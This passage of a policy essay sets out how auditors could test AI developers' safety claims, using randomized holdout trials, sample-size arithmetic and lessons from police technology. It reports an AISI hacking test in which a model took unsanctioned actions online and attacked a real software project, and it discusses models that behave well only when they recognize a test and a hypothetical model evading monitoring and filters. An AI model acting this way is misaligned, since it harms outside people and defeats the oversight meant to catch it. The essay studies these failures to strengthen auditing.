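Suppose the developer of a chatbot announces that a new safeguard "halves harmful replies." The claim doesn't specify which replies are harmful, how the developer counted them or what it compared them with. A developer that settles these points after seeing the data can usually find a version of the claim that is true. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, complains that AI companies decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody makes them disclose these decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible. An audit could go further and require the developer to publish them before anyone collects data, as the researchers in the Washington camera trial did with their plan.

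Each step in the table would have prevented or exposed a problem with police technology.

| Audit step | Problem in the police record |
|---|---|
| Fix the claim and its measure in advance | ShotSpotter's promise changed from less gun violence to more lives saved |
| Define the denominator | ShotSpotter's accuracy rate counted unreported errors as successes |
| Choose a comparison | PredPol's 7.4% compared its patrols with a hypothetical day without any |
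| Secure access to raw data | Edgeworth relied on ShotSpotter's own verdicts about errors |
| Separate payment from control | Evolv sponsored a test and drafted its scoring criteria |
| Publish whatever the result | PredPol didn't send customers a study that found uneven patrols |
| Repeat after each update | Newer Tasers worked less often than older ones in three cities |

A safeguard can lower the chatbot's number of harmful replies per 1,000, the obvious measure, without protecting anyone. Suppose a user asks for advice on starving herself. The old version answers at once, while the new version refuses three times and then answers her fourth, reworded request. She gets the same advice from both versions, but the share of harmful replies falls from 100% to 25%.

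Counting accounts avoids this problem. The developer and the auditor could agree to measure the share of accounts that receive at least one harmful reply within 30 days. They would define a harmful reply as one that encourages self-harm or an eating disorder, or gives instructions for either.

This is still a process measure, so the developer couldn't use a good result to claim that fewer people come to harm. Testing that claim would take a far larger study. If the chatbot caused a serious injury to one user in 100,000 each month, researchers would need about 4.7 million users in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 50% drop in that rate. They would also need to find out what happened to users after they closed the app.

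### A lottery among accounts

A developer can release a safeguard to some users before others, and an auditor can turn the staged release into a randomized trial by drawing lots for the order. Accounts in the later group keep the existing safeguards for 30 days while the others get the new one. The auditor should run the lottery and keep the list of assignments, so that the developer can't move accounts between groups later.

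Suppose that 2 in 1,000 accounts receive a harmful reply in a month with the existing safeguards, and the new one really cuts this to 1 in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the trial needs this many accounts in each group:

n = 2.8² × (0.002 × 0.998 + 0.001 × 0.999) ÷ (0.002 − 0.001)² ≈ 23,500

The auditor would analyze the results by intention-to-treat, comparing accounts by the group the lottery assigned them to, whether or not they received the safeguard. If a tenth of the users assigned to the safeguard keep an old version of the app and never receive it, a safeguard that halves harm among those who do will show a 45% reduction across the group. The 45% figure is the right one for a customer who wants to know what the release achieved. Users who quit in frustration also stay in the count, although the trial can't show what another company's chatbot tells them if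 they switch. Some people have two accounts and could end up in both groups, so the lottery should assign linked accounts to the same group where the developer can identify them.

A month of conversations from 47,000 accounts would be too much for people to read, so the auditor would use software to find suspicious replies. People would grade those replies and a random sample of the rest, and the sample would provide an estimate of how much the software missed. The graders shouldn't know which group a reply came from.

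Suppose the trial finds harmful replies in 47 holdout accounts and 24 accounts with the safeguard. That is a 49% fall, with a 95% interval from 17% to 69%. This is good evidence that the safeguard works, but it doesn't establish that the safeguard halves harmful replies. Narrowing the interval to between 45% and 55% would take about 576,000 accounts in each group, nearly 25 times as many. A large developer has enough users for that, but it would be simpler to let it advertise the bottom of the interval, a reduction of at least 17%.

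### Replies that graders cannot classify

Graders will disagree about some replies. The clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of them. Suppose that another 20 accounts in each group received a reply that graders could not classify, but none that was clearly harmful. The result would then depend on how the auditor treats those accounts.

| Treatment of unclear accounts | Harmful, holdout | Harmful, safeguard | Fall | 95% interval |
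|---|---|---|---|---|
| None count as harmful | 47 | 24 | 49% | 17% to 69% fall |
| All count as harmful | 67 | 44 | 34% | 4% to 55% fall |
| Only those in the holdout count | 67 | 24 | 64% | 43% to 78% fall |
| Only those with the safeguard count | 47 | 44 | 6% | 38% fall to 41% rise |

The last two rows are extremes, like the 13% and 95% limits for New York's gunshot alerts. The true value probably lies well between them, but the auditor should not assume that unclear replies are equally harmful in both groups, because a safeguard might turn plainly harmful replies into unclear ones without making the chatbot safer. If the auditor ignored unclear replies, that change would count as a success.

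Adding accounts wouldn't solve this, because the number of unclear replies would grow too. The auditor needs better definitions, tested on old conversations before the trial, and a rule for settling disagreements. The report should still show the extremes.

### Claims about very rare harms

Some safety claims concern a rate, such as fewer than 1 harmful reply in 100,000 conversations. To support that claim, an auditor would need about 300,000 independent trials with no harmful reply. This number comes from the rule of three, which this report also applied to Taser trials without deaths, since 3 ÷ 300,000 is 1 in 100,000. If one trial produced a harmful reply, the auditor would need about 474,000 trials in total to support the same limit.

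A developer can easily generate 300,000 test conversations, but they may not be independent. If it writes 3,000 prompts and has software reword each one 100 times, the model may handle every version of those 3,000 and still fail on something nobody thought to ask. The auditor should draw the conversations at random from the kind of use the claim covers. Graders also have to recognize harmful replies. If they miss half, the auditor needs 600,000 clean trials.

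Even at a rate this low, a chatbot that handles 100 million conversations a day could produce 1,000 harmful replies a day.

### Harms with no past cases

Police shootings and burglaries happen often enough for researchers to count, and most leave some record. The kind of AI catastrophe a safeguard is meant to prevent may never have happened, so a trial can't measure how much the safeguard reduces the risk.

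The best substitute is to measure the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, as the biology trial did with laboratory tasks, and to investigate near misses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, notes that near misses in safety-critical industries often give early warning of a later failure.

Auditors of AI safety claims need full logs as well as test scores. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a near miss during its July 2026 hacking tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the technical paper's count of 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts. An auditor who checked only whether the models solved the puzzles could have missed all of them.

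Measuring each step towards a disaster separately doesn't give a reliable probability of the disaster itself. Suppose a disaster would require a model to form a harmful aim, evade monitoring and get past a security filter, and tests put the chance of each at 1 in 100. If the steps are independent, the combined risk is 1 in a million. But a model able to evade the monitoring might almost always get past the filter too, and then the risk is closer to 1 in 10,000. Evidence about police technology doesn't help to choose between those figures. An auditor can check that the developer's evidence is genuine and its reasoning sound, but should not certify a probability of catastrophe that nobody can measure.

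### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a gunshot sensor, an AI model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. AISI advises caution about its own results on whether models sabotage safety research, partly because models increasingly recognize evaluations.

A new model can look safer than its predecessor only because it recognizes more tests. Suppose a model attacks outsiders in 10% of the runs it doesn't recognize as tests and in none of the runs it does. If it recognizes 20% of tests, auditors will measure an attack rate of 8%. If a new model behaves the same way but recognizes 80% of tests, they will measure 2%.

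AISI's hacking incident shows how hard it can be to know what a model took to be real. In the technical paper that Willison quotes, AISI said it was uncertain how far the model had recognized that it was acting against real people. AISI's October 2026 follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. Clearer limits on the test might have prevented the attack if the model thought the project was part of the exercise, but if it knew the project was real, the problem is how it treats people. An auditor who can't tell which explanation is true should not assume the milder one.

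One remedy is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup whose transcripts the tested models could not reliably distinguish from real use. A later model might still spot differences that those models missed, so auditors would have to repeat the check for each new model.

The staged release works better for common harms, because its conversations come from real users and the model has no artificial test to recognize. It is no use for harms too serious to risk even once, and it would not expose a model that behaves well until it gets a rare opportunity to do serious damage. For those cases, no existing method gives an auditor good grounds to rule out that a model is behaving well only because it recognizes the test.

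### Models that change within months

Police departments used the same Taser model for years, but a developer may replace a chatbot within months. If a chatbot is in use for 120 days and the trial and grading take 45, users have an audited figure for at most the last 75 days.

The risk can also change while the model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues list changes that could matter, such as giving the model a new tool, relaxing a filter or sending some users' requests to a different model. They want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

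A developer could make the random holdout a routine part of every release, so auditors wouldn't have to design a new trial each time. After smaller changes, they could replay a fixed sample of past conversations and repeat the full trial only if the results changed. This would keep estimates for common harms reasonably current. A much more capable model would still need to be tested for dangerous capabilities before release, because evidence from older models wouldn't apply to it.

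### Withholding a safeguard

If the safeguard works as claimed, the holdout will cause about 24 more people to receive a harmful reply during the month. Some of them may be in danger, so the developer needs a good reason to delay the safeguard for them.

The best justification for withholding the safeguard from some users at first is that it might not work, or could even do harm, for instance if a blunt refusal stops someone in distress from asking for help. Releasing it to everyone at once would expose many more people to an untested change. If the developer has to release the safeguard gradually anyway, as Washington did with its cameras, a lottery is also a fair way to set the order.

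The auditor can limit how many accounts go without the safeguard, and for how long. Grading four times as many accounts with the safeguard as without it would shrink the holdout to about 17,600 accounts, although the total number to grade would nearly double. The plan could set a date for an early check, and the auditor could end the trial then if the benefit was already clear. Accounts that show signs of a crisis could get the safeguard immediately, but the trial's result would then not apply to them.

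An auditor could also replay real conversations through both versions without sending the new replies to anyone. This withholds nothing from users, but it can't show how they would respond to a refusal, including whether they would reword the request until they got an answer.

None of these arguments would justify a holdout for a safeguard that stops people from building biological weapons, because a single failure could kill a great many people. The developer should apply that safeguard to everyone, and auditors should test it in controlled conditions and accept weaker evidence about how much it helps in practice.

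### Who would do the auditing

Governments and companies have proposed several arrangements, and some are already in force.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Who checks | Powers and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | An outside auditor that each company hires | No date for finishing an audit |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Developers test their own models and publish summaries | No duty to engage independent evaluators regularly |
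| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August | The EU's AI Office | Can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government evaluators inside companies | Government could block a release, but most measures would take 18 months to start |
| MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts | Proposed in Congress | Independent verification organizations | Government could block dangerous models |
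| Anthropic's draft bill | Confidential draft, leaked in October | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Government could block a model only for an imminent and very large harm |
| Dario Amodei's November principles | Proposal, partly in use at Anthropic | Outside auditors and evaluators embedded in companies | Embedded evaluators get access like an employee's |

The White House accord will have the quickest effect. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31. Their deadline for minimum internal standards on technical controls is January 31, so auditors could start work before the companies have decided what standards to meet.

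Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's law matters beyond the state. However, the law relies mainly on disclosure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that developers in California and New York must already publish safety frameworks and test summaries, and proposes adding regular independent evaluation. By Brundage and colleagues' classification, California's law also doesn't cover the group of risks that includes emotional dependence and helping users harm themselves. A developer could therefore comply fully with the law without anyone checking its claim to have halved its chatbot's harmful replies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, partly covers this group of risks.

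The proposals in Congress would give governments more power. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before companies used them, even internally. An 18-month delay is long when models change within months, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and to limit the speed of AI development. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, who could notice problems that a visiting evaluator would miss but may also grow close to the people they evaluate. A company that admits them voluntarily can also stop doing so.

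A law that appoints auditors also has to specify what they should measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes an OpenAI proposal for giving much more detail on how federal law would override state law than on the measurement methods, risk thresholds and institutions for assessing models. Without agreed measures, an auditor with excellent access could still approve a claim as vague as "halves harmful replies."

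### Access and payment

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks or months testing a system from the outside, using some internal documents, and take most of the company's statements on trust. At the second, they spend months examining internal records, interviewing staff and confirming that the model they tested is the one customers use. The two highest levels are meant to detect deliberate deception and aren't yet feasible. The chatbot trial would need close to second-level access, because an outsider can't see replies to real users or check that the developer followed the lottery.

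Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavorable conclusion if a developer refuses, without good reason, to provide records. Otherwise a company could protect its claim by withholding the evidence against it. The developer should get a fixed period to correct factual errors and identify genuine secrets. The auditor should decide the wording and publish the result on a date set in advance, to avoid repeated redrafting like that between Evolv and its laboratory, which went through at least 14 drafts.

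Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). That rule is too weak because evaluators may depend on repeat business. An evaluator that a developer pays $500,000 twice a year would receive the current fee whatever it found, but a harsh report could cost it the next fee. Hashim also considers the draft as a whole much weaker than an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026).

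Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and use standard contracts, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. But they clearly rule out payment by the audited company only at the two highest levels of audit. A levy on all developers would work better at every level. A public body would use the money to hire auditors and assign them to companies.

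Government evaluators would also avoid dependence on the developer's fees. Brundage and colleagues instead prefer private auditors under public supervision, arguing that governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. Their argument is reasonable, but some of them work for organizations that evaluate AI models and could gain business from such a system. Governments have interests too, especially when they use the models they evaluate or want their own country's companies to succeed.

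### Cost, secrets and small firms

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the highest levels. The leading developers can afford this. Costs would rise if every minor update required a full audit, which is another reason to use cheap replays for small changes.

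The objection about secrets is weaker for the chatbot trial than for a full company audit, because the trial's auditors need the assignment list and the conversations but not the model's internal workings. Users' privacy is a more serious concern, so the developer should remove names and other identifying details before graders read the conversations.

Deeper audits put trade secrets at risk. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises or on monitored computers, as outside experts do before a corporate merger. Anthropic and AISI have also tried software that lets both sides run an evaluation while protecting their confidential material, though only on small systems that customers weren't using. These methods protect secrets from leaks, but when the decisive evidence is itself secret, the public still has to trust the auditor's judgment, as with METR's redacted study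 of Anthropic.

Audits could also favor large firms, which can spread a fixed cost over more customers. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow down. Rules that a leading company proposes might benefit the public and still burden its rivals. Setting the levy in proportion to revenue and limiting mandatory audits to the most capable models would both help. Brundage and colleagues would include only developers whose models are within about a year of the best.

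A firm with 20,000 users still can't enroll a sample of 47,000 accounts, however cheap the audit is. It could join other firms in testing a shared safeguard, or it could make a more modest claim that doesn't require a trial, such as that it has added a safeguard and doesn't yet know how well it works.
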